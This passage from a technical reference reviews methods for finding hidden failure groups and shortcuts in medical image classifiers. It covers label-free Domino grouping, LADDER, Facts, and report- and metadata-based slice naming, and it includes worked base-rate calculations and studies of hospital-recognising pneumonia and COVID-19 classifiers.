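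Another approach is to change the training data. Jabbour and colleagues trained networks to diagnose heart failure on data in which a chosen attribute was correlated with the diagnosis, then tested them on data in which it was not. With training data skewed towards older patients, an ordinary network had an AUROC of only 0.66. Training the network first on pneumonia data without the skew, then adjusting only the last layer for heart failure, raised the AUROC to 0.84. Researchers could similarly train one atelectasis classifier on data in which cables are equally common with and without the disease, and another on data in which they are not. A difference between the two would show that networks readily learn this shortcut, but it would not prove that the original classifier had done so.

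The proposed explanation for the gap between men and women is easier to test. Researchers would need to label cables in a few hundred test images of each sex, with and without atelectasis, and repeat the balanced comparison that Olesen and colleagues made for drains. Restricting the comparison to bedside X-rays would also remove some of the difference in how ill the patients are.

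## Hidden groups in chest X-rays and skin lesions found without labels

Olesen and colleagues separated diseased from healthy images before clustering them, and Domino also uses the true diagnosis to form its groups. But a hospital using a classifier usually has no confirmed diagnosis for a new image, so in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) removed the diagnosis from Domino. They then looked for groups of chest X-rays and skin lesion photographs on which the classifier performed poorly. Their 2026 study of enlarged hearts, described earlier, follows up on this work.

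### Grouping by appearance and prediction

The simplified method uses two things about each image: its embedding from CLIP, the general image-text network, and the classifier's prediction. In the notation used for Domino, the probability that image i belongs to slice j is proportional to

wⱼ Nⱼ(zᵢ) P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ.

This is Domino's formula without the term for the true label. γ sets how much the prediction counts compared with the embedding. Bissoto and colleagues fitted 15 groups on validation images and used the formula to assign test images to them. It can also assign a new patient's image, because it doesn't use the diagnosis. Measuring a group's accuracy still requires labels, which the researchers had for both the validation and test images.

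Without the true label, the method can separate wrong predictions from correct ones only if their images have different embeddings. If the embeddings do not distinguish collapsed from healthy lungs, the collapses that the drain rule misses remain mixed with correctly classified healthy lungs, as they would with Spotlight.

### Performance gap and purity

Bissoto and colleagues judged the groups by two measures. The performance gap is the accuracy of the best group minus that of the worst:

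performance gap = maxₛ accuracy(s) − minₛ accuracy(s).

Purity measures how well the groups line up with a recorded attribute. For each value of the attribute, such as male or female, take the groups in which that value is the most common and find the highest

n(s,a) / (n(s) + c).

Here n(s) is the number of images in group s, n(s,a) is the number with value a, and c is a constant that lowers the score of small groups. The purity is the average of the best group's score for each value. Suppose c is 10, the best group for men has 90 men among 100 patients, and the best group for women has 40 women among 50. Their scores are 90/110 = 0.82 and 40/60 = 0.67, so the purity is 0.74.

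Purity depends only on the best group for each value, so the other 13 groups could be evenly mixed without changing it. Low purity is therefore good evidence that the groups do not follow an attribute, but high purity is weaker evidence that they do.

The researchers also used purity to choose γ. As they raised γ, the performance gap grew before purity began to fall, and they chose the value just before purity dropped sharply. This was 10 for chest X-rays and 50 for skin lesions. The grouping needs no attribute labels, but tuning γ this way does, so a hospital without those labels could not repeat the tuning. For X-rays, it could fall back on 10, which the Domino researchers also used. The much higher value for skin lesions suggests that a setting that suits one kind of image may not suit another.

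### Two planted marks

To test on shortcuts they knew in advance, Bissoto and colleagues added two artificial marks to CheXpert Plus, a version of CheXpert with more metadata. The marks were a hospital tag in the bottom left corner and a set of bright vertical lines. The classifier had to detect an enlarged heart. At bias level p, each mark appeared independently with probability p in images of enlarged hearts and 1 − p in the rest. They tried p = 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. In the test set, each mark was equally common in images with and without an enlarged heart. The researchers treated the lines as a recorded attribute and the tag as hidden.

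A calculation shows why a hidden mark matters. The overall results in the follow-up imply that about 15% of the test images show an enlarged heart. With that share and a bias level of 0.8, 74% of training images with both marks would show an enlarged heart, compared with 15% of those with one mark and 1% of those with neither. A classifier that used only the marks would do best to report an enlarged heart when both were present. On the balanced test set, it would perform as follows.

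| Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Both marks | 15% |
| One mark or neither | 85% |
| All images with lines | 50% |
| All images without lines | 85% |

Someone who knew only about the lines would find a gap of 35 points, half the gap of 70 points between the true groups.

Similarly, the trained classifiers' accuracy gap between images with and without lines grew with the bias level, but the gaps between the four combinations of marks were much larger. The purest discovered groups had about the same accuracies as those four combinations. Bissoto and colleagues show this match in a plot but do not give it a score. At a bias level of 0.7, one discovered group matched none of the four combinations in either accuracy or content, and they suggest that unknown features of the original X-rays may explain such differences. In the follow-up, they report that the method found separate groups for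 all four combinations at a bias level of 0.8, with only mild mixing.

The balanced test set made the marks easier to find. If the test images had the same bias as the training images, the classifier in the example would be right on 74% of images with both marks, 85% with one and 99% with neither. The gap would shrink from 70 points to 25, although the classifier would rely on the marks just as much. A test set from the same source as the training data will usually have a similar bias.

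### Results on real X-rays and skin photographs

On the unaltered X-rays, the method repeatedly found groups with less than 60% accuracy, while most groups had about 90%. Splitting the images by recorded attributes gave groups with a narrower range of accuracy and none below 60%. The discovered groups had low purity for sex, age and ethnicity, so these attributes do not account for them. Embeddings from the biomedical version of CLIP gave similar accuracy gaps and purities.

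The skin images came from the collection described in *The SLICE-3D dataset* (Kurtansky, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024). It contains 401,059 pictures of single lesions, cropped from whole-body photographs taken at seven centres, and only 393 of the lesions are malignant. Bissoto and colleagues split the collection by patient and tested on 68,496 images. The worst group had 721 benign lesions and 17 malignant ones, and the classifier was right on only 5% of them.

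Purity for sex was again low, but the groups matched the colour and area of the lesions well. Bissoto and colleagues note that colour matters in diagnosing melanoma and take the match as evidence that the method does not just follow low-level visual features. But colour in these pictures also depends on lighting, which Kurtansky and colleagues name as the main technical cause of differences in hue. Of the pictures taken in ordinary white light, 99% came from New York, so groups that differ in lesion colour could partly reflect how one hospital takes its photographs. Researchers could check this because the collection records the lighting and centre for every image.

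### Why a group of positive predictions looks bad

The classifier was right on about 37 of the group's 738 images, an accuracy of 5%, and wrong on about 701. Only 17 of the images show malignant lesions, so at least 97% of the errors are false alarms. The classifier therefore called nearly every benign lesion in the group malignant. The accuracy doesn't measure how well it detected the cancers, because it could have found all 17 or none of them and still been right on about 5% of the images.

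When a disease is rare, most positive predictions are wrong even if the classifier is good. With sensitivity s, specificity c and a share π of diseased images, the accuracy among positive predictions is

sπ / (sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π)).

The next table applies this to a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, with the images grouped only by whether the classifier's prediction was positive or negative.

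| Share of images with the disease | Accuracy, positive predictions | Accuracy, negative predictions | Performance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 76% | 98% | 22 points |
| 1% | 15% | over 99% | 85 points |
| 0.1%, as in the skin collection | 2% | over 99% | 98 points |

This calculation does not involve a shortcut. Any method that groups positive predictions together will find a large gap when the disease is rare, and a high γ makes such grouping more likely. In the earlier Domino example, one slice's eightfold advantage on the prediction grows to about 10⁴⁵ at a γ of 50, enough to outweigh almost any difference in the embeddings.

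The skin group also has a higher rate of cancer, with 2.3% of its lesions malignant compared with 0.1% in the whole collection. The classifier therefore had some reason to flag these lesions, though it was usually wrong. A few of the apparent false alarms may be malignant, because almost none of the lesions labelled benign were biopsied. Doctors had seen them during a full skin examination and found no cause for concern.

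The same reasoning applies to the worst group of X-rays in the follow-up, in which the classifier called nearly every heart enlarged and was right 61% of the time. Its overall sensitivity was 47%, its specificity 94% and its accuracy 87%, which implies that about 58% of its positive predictions were correct, give or take about 5 points for rounding. The classifier was therefore no less accurate in the worst group than in its positive predictions generally.

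| Division of the X-rays | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded attributes | 80% | 94% |
| 15 discovered groups | 61% | 92% |
| Positive and negative predictions (calculated) | 58% | 91% |

Sorting the images by prediction alone produces as large a gap as the 15 discovered groups. The comparison with recorded attributes is therefore uneven, because the discovered groups depend on the classifier's output, while sex and age do not.

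Bissoto and colleagues recognise that accuracy may differ between groups partly because the disease is more common in some than in others. They argue that this cannot be the whole explanation, because sensitivity and AUROC also varied, and neither depends on the share of diseased images. But defining a group by the model's predictions changes both. A group of positive predictions has a sensitivity near 100% by construction. Its AUROC falls because the easiest healthy images, those with low scores, are excluded. If the scores of diseased and healthy images follow two bell curves of equal width that match the overall AUROC of 0.86 and specificity of 94%, the AUROC among positive predictions alone is about 0.69. The worst group had an AUROC of 0.67, with a margin of error of 0.03.

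A shortcut could still have caused many of these false positives. To look for one, researchers would have to compare images with the same prediction and identify what the false positives share that the true positives lack. *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025), a statistical toolbox for such analyses, stresses that valid comparisons need measures that account for differences in group size and in how common the disease is.

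### The reviewers' questions and the follow-up

One reviewer of the 2025 paper asked how many images each group contained, since very small groups might not be meaningful. Another objected that the paper had no statistical tests of whether discovered groups differed significantly from known ones. A third asked what anyone could do about a gap after finding it. Bissoto and colleagues promised to add the group sizes and said they would run further tests in a follow-up.

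In the follow-up, the X-ray groups contain 223 to 4,354 images each. Besides the differences in accuracy reported earlier, sensitivity differed significantly from that of the remaining images in 7 of the 15 groups, and specificity in 10. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the tests do not resolve the base-rate problem, because a group made up of positive predictions would also differ significantly. The follow-up covers only chest X-rays, so the skin group still has no such test.

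The extra measures also reveal groups that accuracy alone would miss. In one group, in which many patients had tubes or other support devices, the classifier was right on 91% of images but found only 15% of the enlarged hearts. In another, with many heavy men, it was right on 89% of images but found only 10% of the enlarged hearts, with a margin of error of 10 points. Because the disease is uncommon in both groups, missing most cases hardly lowers accuracy, and a ranking by accuracy would put neither group among the worst. Grouping negative predictions together lowers sensitivity by construction, so these figures need the same caution as the false alarms. Still, missed cases of collapsed lung without a drain would fall into just this kind of group. *Uncovering Overconfident Failures in CXR Models via Augmentation-Sensitivity Risk Scoring* (2025) groups X-rays by how much the classifier's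 output changes when the image is altered, and reports recall (another name for sensitivity) for each group, which shows how much disease the classifier misses there.

The 2025 study did not trace any of the real groups to a named cause. In the follow-up, Bissoto and colleagues noticed pacemakers in many images of the second-worst X-ray group. They concluded that the classifier relied on pacemakers and did worse because of it. In this group the classifier had a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 76%, so it reported enlarged hearts more readily than usual. A shortcut that raises the score of every patient with a pacemaker could explain this, but so could a method that formed the group partly by collecting high scores, or patients whose hearts are harder to judge. The classifier ranked patients within the group about as well as it did overall, with an AUROC of 0.87.

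The researchers then retrained the classifier, using membership of this group as the label, with a method that concentrates on the group with the largest error. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, rose from 70.0% to 73.2% on images with pacemakers. The pacemaker labels covered only 200 test images, so each figure has a standard error of about 3 points. The starting 70.0% also matched the classifier's balanced accuracy on the whole test set. The experiment therefore offers little evidence that pacemakers had lowered performance, but it does show how an unnamed group can be used in training.

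### Monitoring a classifier in use

Bissoto and colleagues propose that a manufacturer measure each group's accuracy on labelled images before release. When a new patient's image falls into a group with low accuracy, the system could warn the doctor or send the case to a specialist. For the worst X-ray group, the warning would only tell the doctor that positive results are often wrong, which the manufacturer could say without clustering. Warnings about groups where the classifier misses disease would be more useful, because the doctor has no obvious reason to recheck a negative result.

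A stored accuracy can also become out of date. If the X-ray classifier were used at a clinic where only 5% of patients had an enlarged heart, and its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the share of its positive predictions that were correct would fall from 58% to 29%. The images might look no different, and nobody would notice the change without new diagnoses.

Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025), in *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, tested whether a classifier's confidence could be used to estimate its performance on unlabelled images. One method uses labelled images to set a confidence threshold. If the classifier is right on 87% of them, the threshold is the confidence level that 87% exceed. The estimated accuracy on new images is the share that exceed the same threshold. Across the methods they compared, accuracy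 estimates were off by 0.7 percentage points on average for new images from the same collection and by about 5 points for images from other collections.

They also planted a shortcut by adding white bars to X-rays, mostly those showing fluid around the lungs. As images that broke this pattern became more common in the test set, the estimated accuracy fell but stayed above the true accuracy. A classifier misled by a shortcut can be confidently wrong, so its confidence is least reliable for the patients whom the shortcut harms. All the methods also performed poorly when the share of diseased patients changed.

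Even with an accurate warning, a doctor does not learn what is wrong with the images in a group. Li and colleagues criticise discovered groups for this and instead train networks to estimate named attributes, such as age band or image quality, from the image itself. They correct the estimated probabilities using a small set of images with recorded attributes. The groups have names from the start, and a hospital can use them for images without recorded metadata. But the method covers only attributes chosen in advance, so it would not have produced a pacemaker group unless someone had already listed pacemakers as an attribute.

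## Using radiology reports and file headers to name the shortcut

Bissoto and colleagues could not name some of their groups, and the method of Li and colleagues covers only attributes that someone lists in advance. Radiologists' reports are another source of names, because they describe what an image shows, including things for which a database has no field. In *LADDER*, Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2025) search such text for a description of what a classifier's errors have in common. Their method, also called LADDER, does not use clustering, which they say produces incoherent slices. They also object that a fixed list of attributes leaves some errors unexplained.

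### Subtracting the failures from the successes

LADDER starts with the classifier's embedding Φ(x) of each image x. The classifier was not trained on text, so this embedding can't be compared directly with a sentence. LADDER therefore trains a projection, π, that maps Φ(x) into the embedding space of a separate image-text network, where images lie close to sentences that describe them.

The next step takes images with the same label, such as collapsed lungs, and separates those the classifier got right from those it got wrong. LADDER averages each set and subtracts:

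Δ = mean of π(Φ(x)) over correct images − mean of π(Φ(x)) over wrong images.

Anything equally common in the correct and wrong images cancels out in Δ. Suppose a test set has 100 collapsed lungs, 60 of them with a drain, and the classifier finds 57 of those 60 but only 15 of the other 40. Drains then appear in 57 of the 72 correct images (79%) and 3 of the 28 wrong ones (11%). If one number in the embedding was 1 when a drain was present and 0 otherwise, its value in Δ would be 0.79 − 0.11 = 0.68. A number that recorded fluid around the lung would have a value of zero in Δ if fluid was equally common in both groups.

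LADDER then compares Δ with the embeddings of a large stock of sentences and retrieves the closest. In the example, these would be sentences about drains. A large language model reads them and proposes hypotheses about what the classifier relies on. To test a hypothesis H, LADDER computes how similar each image is to the text that expresses it:

s(x) = π(Φ(x)) · t(H),

where t(H) is the embedding of that text. Images with a similarity below a threshold count as lacking the attribute. If the classifier does markedly worse on them than on the rest, they form an error slice, and the hypothesis supplies its name.

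The direction of the subtraction suits the drain problem. Domino describes a slice by what its images contain, which works badly when the missed collapses share only the lack of a drain. LADDER describes what the correct images contain and the wrong ones don't, so sentences about drains can describe what the errors lack. For false alarms among healthy lungs, the drains are in the wrong images, so Δ points away from sentences about drains. Reversing the subtraction would point it towards them.

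A single average can also mix several causes. If large collapses are easier to detect, Δ points partly towards sentences about large collapses, even if the classifier doesn't use drains. A kind of error that is much rarer than another hardly affects the average.

### From sentences about chest tubes to an error slice

The NIH-CXR14 collection came without its radiology reports, so the sentences have to come from elsewhere. For collapsed lung, the retrieved sentences mentioned chest tubes (also called chest drains), and the language model proposed that the classifier relied on them. *LADDER* reports that when the images were split by whether they showed tubes, accuracy was about 98% for those with tubes and 31% for those without.

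This gap of about 67 points is far larger than the 14 points that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found with a radiologist's labels. But the two results come from different classifiers, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used a very lenient threshold. A stricter one would have widened their gap.

LADDER's split could also widen the accuracy gap. The similarity s(x) depends on the classifier's own embedding, which the classifier also uses to compute its score. If similarity to "chest tube" rises and falls with the score for collapsed lung, the split separates high scores from low ones. Suppose 60% of the collapsed lungs fall on the side with tubes. The reported accuracies then imply that 71% of all the images are classified correctly. Sorting the same images by score and cutting at the same point would give accuracies of 100% and 28%, nearly the reported figures, without any information about tubes.

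A classifier that relied heavily on tubes would give much the same result, so the figures alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Researchers could settle this with human labels, by checking how many of the images below the threshold really have no drain and measuring the classifier's accuracy on groups formed from those labels.

The hypothesis may also come partly from the language model's training data. Chest tubes are the best-known shortcut in chest X-ray research, and the scientific text used for training probably describes them many times. A simple control would be to divide the collapsed lung cases at random, retrieve sentences for the difference between the random groups, and ask the language model for hypotheses again. If it still proposed chest tubes, the proposal would be weak evidence about the classifier.

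### The comparison with Domino and Facts

*LADDER* compares the method with two earlier ones, Domino and Facts, on NIH-CXR14 and two mammography collections, RSNA-Mammo and VinDr-Mammo. It reports higher precision at 10 for the method than for the earlier two.

As in the earlier NIH example, a high score on the drain slice is easy to get. With accuracies of 98% and 31%, ten missed cases picked at random would have an average precision at 10 between 0.90 and 0.97, if drains were present in 50% to 80% of all the collapses. Precision at 10 can therefore barely show whether one method is better than another on this slice. LADDER's advantage over clustering, if it has one, is that it names the slice.

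In *FACTS*, Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues (2023) first train a new network to rely more heavily on the shortcut. They use the same data but add a strong penalty on large weights, which keeps the network simple. A simple network tends to learn whichever feature is easiest, and they assume that this is the shortcut. They choose the penalty strength at which the network's probability for the correct label varies most among images of the same class, since a network that depends on the shortcut is confidently right on some images and confidently wrong on others.

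They then fit a separate mixture model to each class. Each model resembles Domino's but uses the simplified network's full output scores instead of the predicted label alone. On a set of everyday photographs in which 95% of the images with a given background showed the same kind of object, this raised precision at 10 from 0.38 to 0.62. A user sees the slices with the lowest accuracy.

| Precision at 10, photographs | Domino | Facts |
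|---|---|---|
| Birds on land or water (Waterbirds) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Blond and non-blond celebrities (CelebA) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Objects in six settings (NICO++), 75% correlation | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| The same, 95% correlation | 0.27 | 0.62 |

Facts and Domino tie when there are one or two slices to find. Facts does much better on NICO++, where each class has five slices, but its best-matching slices still recovered only 34% of the images in the true slices on average, against 15% for Domino.

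Amplification helps because it can reveal a shortcut that doesn't show up in an ordinary network's training errors. On the NICO++ training images, an ordinary network was almost equally accurate whether or not the background matched the object, with a gap of 0.1 percentage points, apparently because it had memorised the exceptions. The simplified network had a gap of 23 points.

But a hospital wouldn't use the simplified network. A slice from Facts shows that the data contain an easy correlation, and someone has to measure the original classifier on that slice to find out whether it relies on the correlation. Facts also needs the training data, so a hospital couldn't apply it to a commercial product, as it could with Domino. Yenamandra and colleagues tested Facts only on photographs, and its medical scores come from Ghosh and colleagues.

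### Calcifications can be a sign of cancer

For mammograms, *LADDER* treats calcifications as a shortcut. These are small calcium deposits in the breast that show up as bright specks. The classifiers did worse on positive images without calcifications. As with drains, the argument is that the classifiers have learned to look for calcifications and miss the disease when they are absent.

Calcifications help radiologists find breast cancer, so they differ from drains, which treat a collapsed lung but aren't used to diagnose it. BI-RADS, the American College of Radiology's standard for breast imaging reports, sorts calcifications by shape and distribution. It classes some as typically benign, such as those along the walls of arteries, and others as suspicious, such as fine branching lines. In ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer confined to the milk ducts, calcifications are often the only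 visible sign. A classifier that gives a higher score to fine branching calcifications is therefore using a sign that radiologists also use.

A lower score without calcifications can also have a cause other than a shortcut. Cancers that don't calcify may appear as a faint mass in dense tissue or as a slight disturbance of the breast's structure, and both are hard to see. The mammography study described at the start of this reference reported more missed findings where there was such a disturbance. Under the definition used here, a sign of the disease is not a shortcut, however large the gap in accuracy.

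Calcifications could still partly be a shortcut, because a classifier might respond to any bright speck, including those in artery walls. Researchers could test this on mammograms of women without cancer by comparing scores for images with typically benign calcifications, suspicious ones and none. If benign calcifications raised the score as much as suspicious ones, the classifier would be using brightness instead of the features that make a calcification suspicious. The LADDER split only compares images with and without calcifications, so it can't show which of these the classifier uses.

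LADDER also uses its hypotheses to retrain the classifier, so it matters whether a hypothesis names a shortcut or a real sign of disease. Making a collapsed-lung classifier less dependent on drains removes information that is useless for diagnosis. But a mammogram classifier that relies less on calcifications could become worse at finding early cancers, and the accuracy gap might still shrink.

LADDER may have picked out a genuine sign of disease because of the text it searched. Ghosh and colleagues had no free-text reports for the mammograms, and instead built sentences from templates of findings that radiologists had defined. Most of those findings matter for diagnosis, so anything the method labels as a shortcut will probably be a sign of disease. It can't retrieve a sentence about a skin marker or a scanner's noise pattern unless someone wrote a template for it.

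Facts has a related weakness because its algorithm doesn't check whether an attribute is relevant to the task, which takes medical knowledge. Yenamandra and colleagues describe misleading attributes as irrelevant, but their formal definition has only two conditions: the attribute is easier to learn than the label, and most images that have it carry one particular label. Suspicious calcifications could meet both, even though they are relevant to the task.

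### Fields in the metadata and the file header

Hospitals store most medical images as DICOM files, whose headers record details of the patient, the examination and the machine. LADDER can prompt the language model with these header fields, instead of report sentences, to identify which ones might explain the errors. *LADDER* describes findings for age, view, implants and photometric interpretation, including performance gaps of 19.5% for age and 10% for photometric interpretation.

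The last of these is a technical field that few clinicians would think to check. It specifies whether software should display the lowest pixel values as black or white. A program that ignores it turns some images into negatives, with dark bones or dark calcifications. A classifier trained mostly on normal images could then do badly on negatives, or the reverse, which would create an error slice even without a shortcut. The field might instead identify a type of scanner whose patients are more often ill.

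Researchers can easily separate these explanations by inverting the pixel values of the affected images, leaving everything else alone, and running the classifier again. If the gap disappeared, the display convention would be the cause. If it remained, they would need to look for another difference between the two sets of files.

Age is harder to interpret. Breast cancer becomes more common with age and breast tissue usually becomes less dense, so both the share of diseased images and the difficulty of reading them change. Even a classifier that used only real signs of cancer would show a gap between age groups. Implants can hide tissue and may have the same effect.

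All four are recorded attributes, so a developer could have tested each one without a language model. But a DICOM header can hold a hundred or more fields, far more than the sex, age and view that most studies check. A language model can explain what the fields mean and suggest which ones to test. Testing 100 irrelevant fields at the usual significance level of 0.05 would make about five appear to matter by chance, so a promising field needs a second test on new images.

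### Reports and metadata inside Domino

Liu and colleagues kept Domino's clustering but changed its inputs. They used BiomedCLIP, an image-text network trained on biomedical publications, to embed the image, the radiologist's report and the DICOM metadata, which they first turned into short phrases. They joined the three embeddings with equal weight, reduced the number of dimensions and ran Domino with γ set to 10. Their method needs only the classifier's predictions, whereas LADDER needs access to the classifier's embedding.

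To name a slice, they compared its words with those of correctly classified images of the same class. TF-IDF is a standard measure of how prominent a word is in a text, which gives less weight to words that occur everywhere. Each word t gets the score

D(t) = mean TF-IDF of t in the error slice − mean TF-IDF of t in the correct images.

The five words with the highest scores describe the slice. As a check, the researchers used BiomedCLIP to measure whether a word matches the images in the error slice better than it matches the correctly classified images.

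They planted three failures in classifiers trained on MIMIC-CXR. In the first, they trained a classifier to detect collapsed lungs on data in which support devices, such as tubes and lines, had a correlation of 0.7 with the absence of a collapse. If collapses and devices each appeared in half of the images, devices would appear in 85% of the images without a collapse and 15% of those with one. In the second, side views made up only 2% of the training images of enlarged hearts. In the third, they mislabelled 30% of the frontal X-rays with a finding.

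They repeated each experiment 100 times, each time with 1,000 training images and 300 test images, and the planted group made up 20% of the test set. They kept a classifier only if its accuracy was at least 10 percentage points lower on the planted group. As a baseline, they calculated the share of all misclassified images that had the planted attribute, without clustering.

| Precision at 10 | Devices (correlation) | Side view (rare) | Frontal view (wrong labels) |
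|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0.567 | 0.621 | 0.667 |
| Report only | 0.578 | 0.736 | 0.687 |
| Metadata only | 0.538 | 0.909 | 0.364 |
| Image and report | 0.565 | 0.696 | 0.649 |
| Image and metadata | 0.638 | 0.761 | 0.687 |
| Report and metadata | 0.551 | 0.852 | 0.744 |
| All three | 0.568 | 0.742 | 0.513 |
| Baseline, all errors | 0.472 | 0.301 | 0.672 |
| Best of five random sets of errors (calculated) | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.84 |

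The last row corrects the published baseline. Liu and colleagues let Domino return up to five slices and reported the one with the highest precision, but made no such selection for the baseline. Keeping the best of five random sets of ten errors would raise the baseline's expected score for devices from 0.47 to about 0.65, which none of the seven combinations reaches. The correction is too severe if Domino often returned fewer than five slices, but it shows that the lead over the published baseline proves little. A user who doesn't already know the shortcut also can't tell which slice has the highest precision.

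For devices, the evidence that clustering beats looking through the errors is weak, which agrees with what *Domino* found for strong correlations. Adding metadata to the image raised precision by 7 points, but adding the report made no difference, even though reports often mention tubes and lines. The words were more useful than the grouping, since the most distinctive ones related to devices, such as "tube" and "line", with every kind of embedding.

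Those words were easy to find because of the direction of the planted correlation. Devices were associated with healthy lungs in the training data, so the classifier missed collapsed lungs when a device was present, and the reports in the error slice mentioned the device. In ordinary hospital data, drains are associated with collapsed lungs, so the classifier misses the cases without a drain. The score D(t) would then put "tube" at the bottom of the list, and someone who read only the five highest words would miss it. LADDER subtracts in the opposite order, so it would rank "tube" near the top.

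The results for side views are clearly better than chance. Metadata alone gave the highest precision, 0.909, as expected, since the metadata include the view. The clustering recovered a field it had received as input, and a developer could have found the same weakness by computing accuracy separately for each view. The image alone gave a precision of 0.621. Reports may do worse than metadata because MIMIC-CXR has one report for each examination, which can include a frontal and a side view, so the word "lateral" in the report applies to both images.

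### Wrong labels and the word "portable"

Only three of the seven combinations beat the original baseline when the planted failure came from wrong labels. With metadata alone, more than half of the runs produced no valid slice. Liu and colleagues explain that wrong labels raised the error rate among images both with and without a finding. The other errors outnumbered the small planted group, and the mixture model favours large clusters. When they increased the planted group from 20% to 30% of the test set, precision improved for every combination.

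They also tried clustering only the misclassified images of each class. In a single trial, precision among the first five images more than doubled for all combinations except metadata alone. This is promising, but, as with *CB-SLICE*, a group made only of mistakes can't show how often the classifier gets that kind of image wrong.

The planted attribute was the frontal view, but the word "portable" came up consistently. Liu and colleagues accept it as a correct explanation because technicians take portable X-rays from the front, usually with the patient in bed. The baseline without clustering produced only the word "normal".

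Many frontal X-rays are not portable, because patients who can stand have them taken in the X-ray department. A developer who took "portable" literally would suspect that the classifier had trouble with very ill patients or with the poorer quality of bedside images. The planted cause was instead in the labels of all frontal X-rays with a finding, and collecting more bedside images would not have corrected those labels.

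Testing the classifier on frontal X-rays taken in the department would expose the mistake. If it did as badly on those as on portable ones, "portable" would be too narrow a description. Johnson and colleagues required this check for the descriptions their students wrote, and words chosen by an algorithm need it too.

*CB-SLICE* objects more generally that slice discovery methods typically generate explanations unconnected to how the model reached its prediction, so the explanations only approximate the source of the error and may be wrong. This objection applies fully to the words that Liu and colleagues extract, which come from reports the classifier never saw. It applies less to LADDER, which starts from the classifier's embedding, although its sentences also come from outside the classifier. The concept models in *CB-SLICE* avoid this problem, but someone has to name the concepts before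 training.

### Attributes that nobody wrote down

LADDER and the method of Liu and colleagues both depend on a written record to name the errors. Radiologists write reports to answer a clinical question, so they describe disease and the position of tubes that could cause harm. They have little reason to mention ECG cables on the skin, the letter that marks the right side or the texture of the image. A machine writes the file header, so it may contain technical details that no radiologist would report. But it doesn't list objects lying on the patient's chest.

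A language model can propose shortcuts that the sentences it receives don't mention. Given several sentences about monitoring and intensive care, it might propose ECG cables from general knowledge. LADDER would then have to find the images with cables by their similarity to that phrase, which works only if the image-text network has learned to match the phrase to images of cables. A network trained on reports that seldom mention cables may not have learned this. Researchers could check with a few hundred hand-labelled X-rays by measuring how well the similarity ranks images with cables above images without them. If the ranking is no better than chance, splitting the images by their similarity to the phrase doesn't test the hypothesis about cables, even when the hypothesis is right.

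Text is therefore most reliable for naming things that people already report, such as drains, and least reliable for the incidental features that make shortcuts hard to anticipate. Olesen and colleagues found the ECG cables without using any text, by looking at the X-rays in their best and worst slices.

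## Scanner and hospital signals that leave few errors

A person can usually see an ECG cable or a drain once they know to look for it. The scanner or hospital that produced an X-ray can leave fainter traces across the whole image, and a classifier can use those traces if the disease is more common at one site than at another. Two well-known studies exposed such shortcuts without grouping the classifiers' errors. They tested classifiers at other hospitals and examined or edited the images.

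### A pneumonia classifier that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three sources. They trained networks on NIH-CXR14 and on images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and used images from Indiana University's network only for testing. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in those from the NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%). Most Mount Sinai patients were too unstable to travel to the radiology department, and the labelling software there also counted reports that mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

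| AUROC by test images | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Trained on Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Trained on both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals had an AUROC of 0.931 on the pooled images but scored much lower on each hospital's images alone. A rule that ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861 on the same pool. This is possible because AUROC compares every patient who has pneumonia with every patient who doesn't. Based on the published rates, in about 73% of these pairs the patient with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH, so a network can order them correctly by recognising the hospital. Ranking by hospital gets the order wrong in fewer than 2% of the pairs.

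At Indiana, the network trained on both hospitals did better than either of the others, so pooling the training data did no obvious harm there, though the Indiana figures are imprecise because that collection has only 39 pneumonia cases. However, the network's score on the pooled test set greatly overstated how well it detected pneumonia.

Zech and colleagues then tested whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible. They assembled sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH. In every set 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and only the division of those cases between the two hospitals varied. With equal rates, the network scored 0.739 on the pooled images and 0.732 at Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on the pooled images and only 0.641 at Indiana. With the rates reversed, it scored 0.849 on the pooled images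 and 0.683 at Indiana. This is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital to predict pneumonia.

A separate network trained to identify the hospital did so correctly for over 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of the Indiana ones. Part of the signal came from the metal tokens that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right, which appear in the corner of the image. But covering the tokens would not have removed the signal, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

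Similar signals can also arise within a single hospital. Another network distinguished portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed the reversal only when they looked through the images afterwards, and they did not test whether the pneumonia classifier used it.

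### COVID-19 classifiers that failed on new data

Many early COVID-19 classifiers were trained on data in which all the COVID-19 patients came from one source and all the other patients from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such classifiers using two datasets. The first combined 408 COVID-19 X-rays, gathered from scientific papers and websites, with X-rays of other patients from NIH-CXR14. The second came entirely from the Valencia region of Spain and contained 1,596 images of COVID-19 patients from several hospitals and 96,270 other images from a single hospital.

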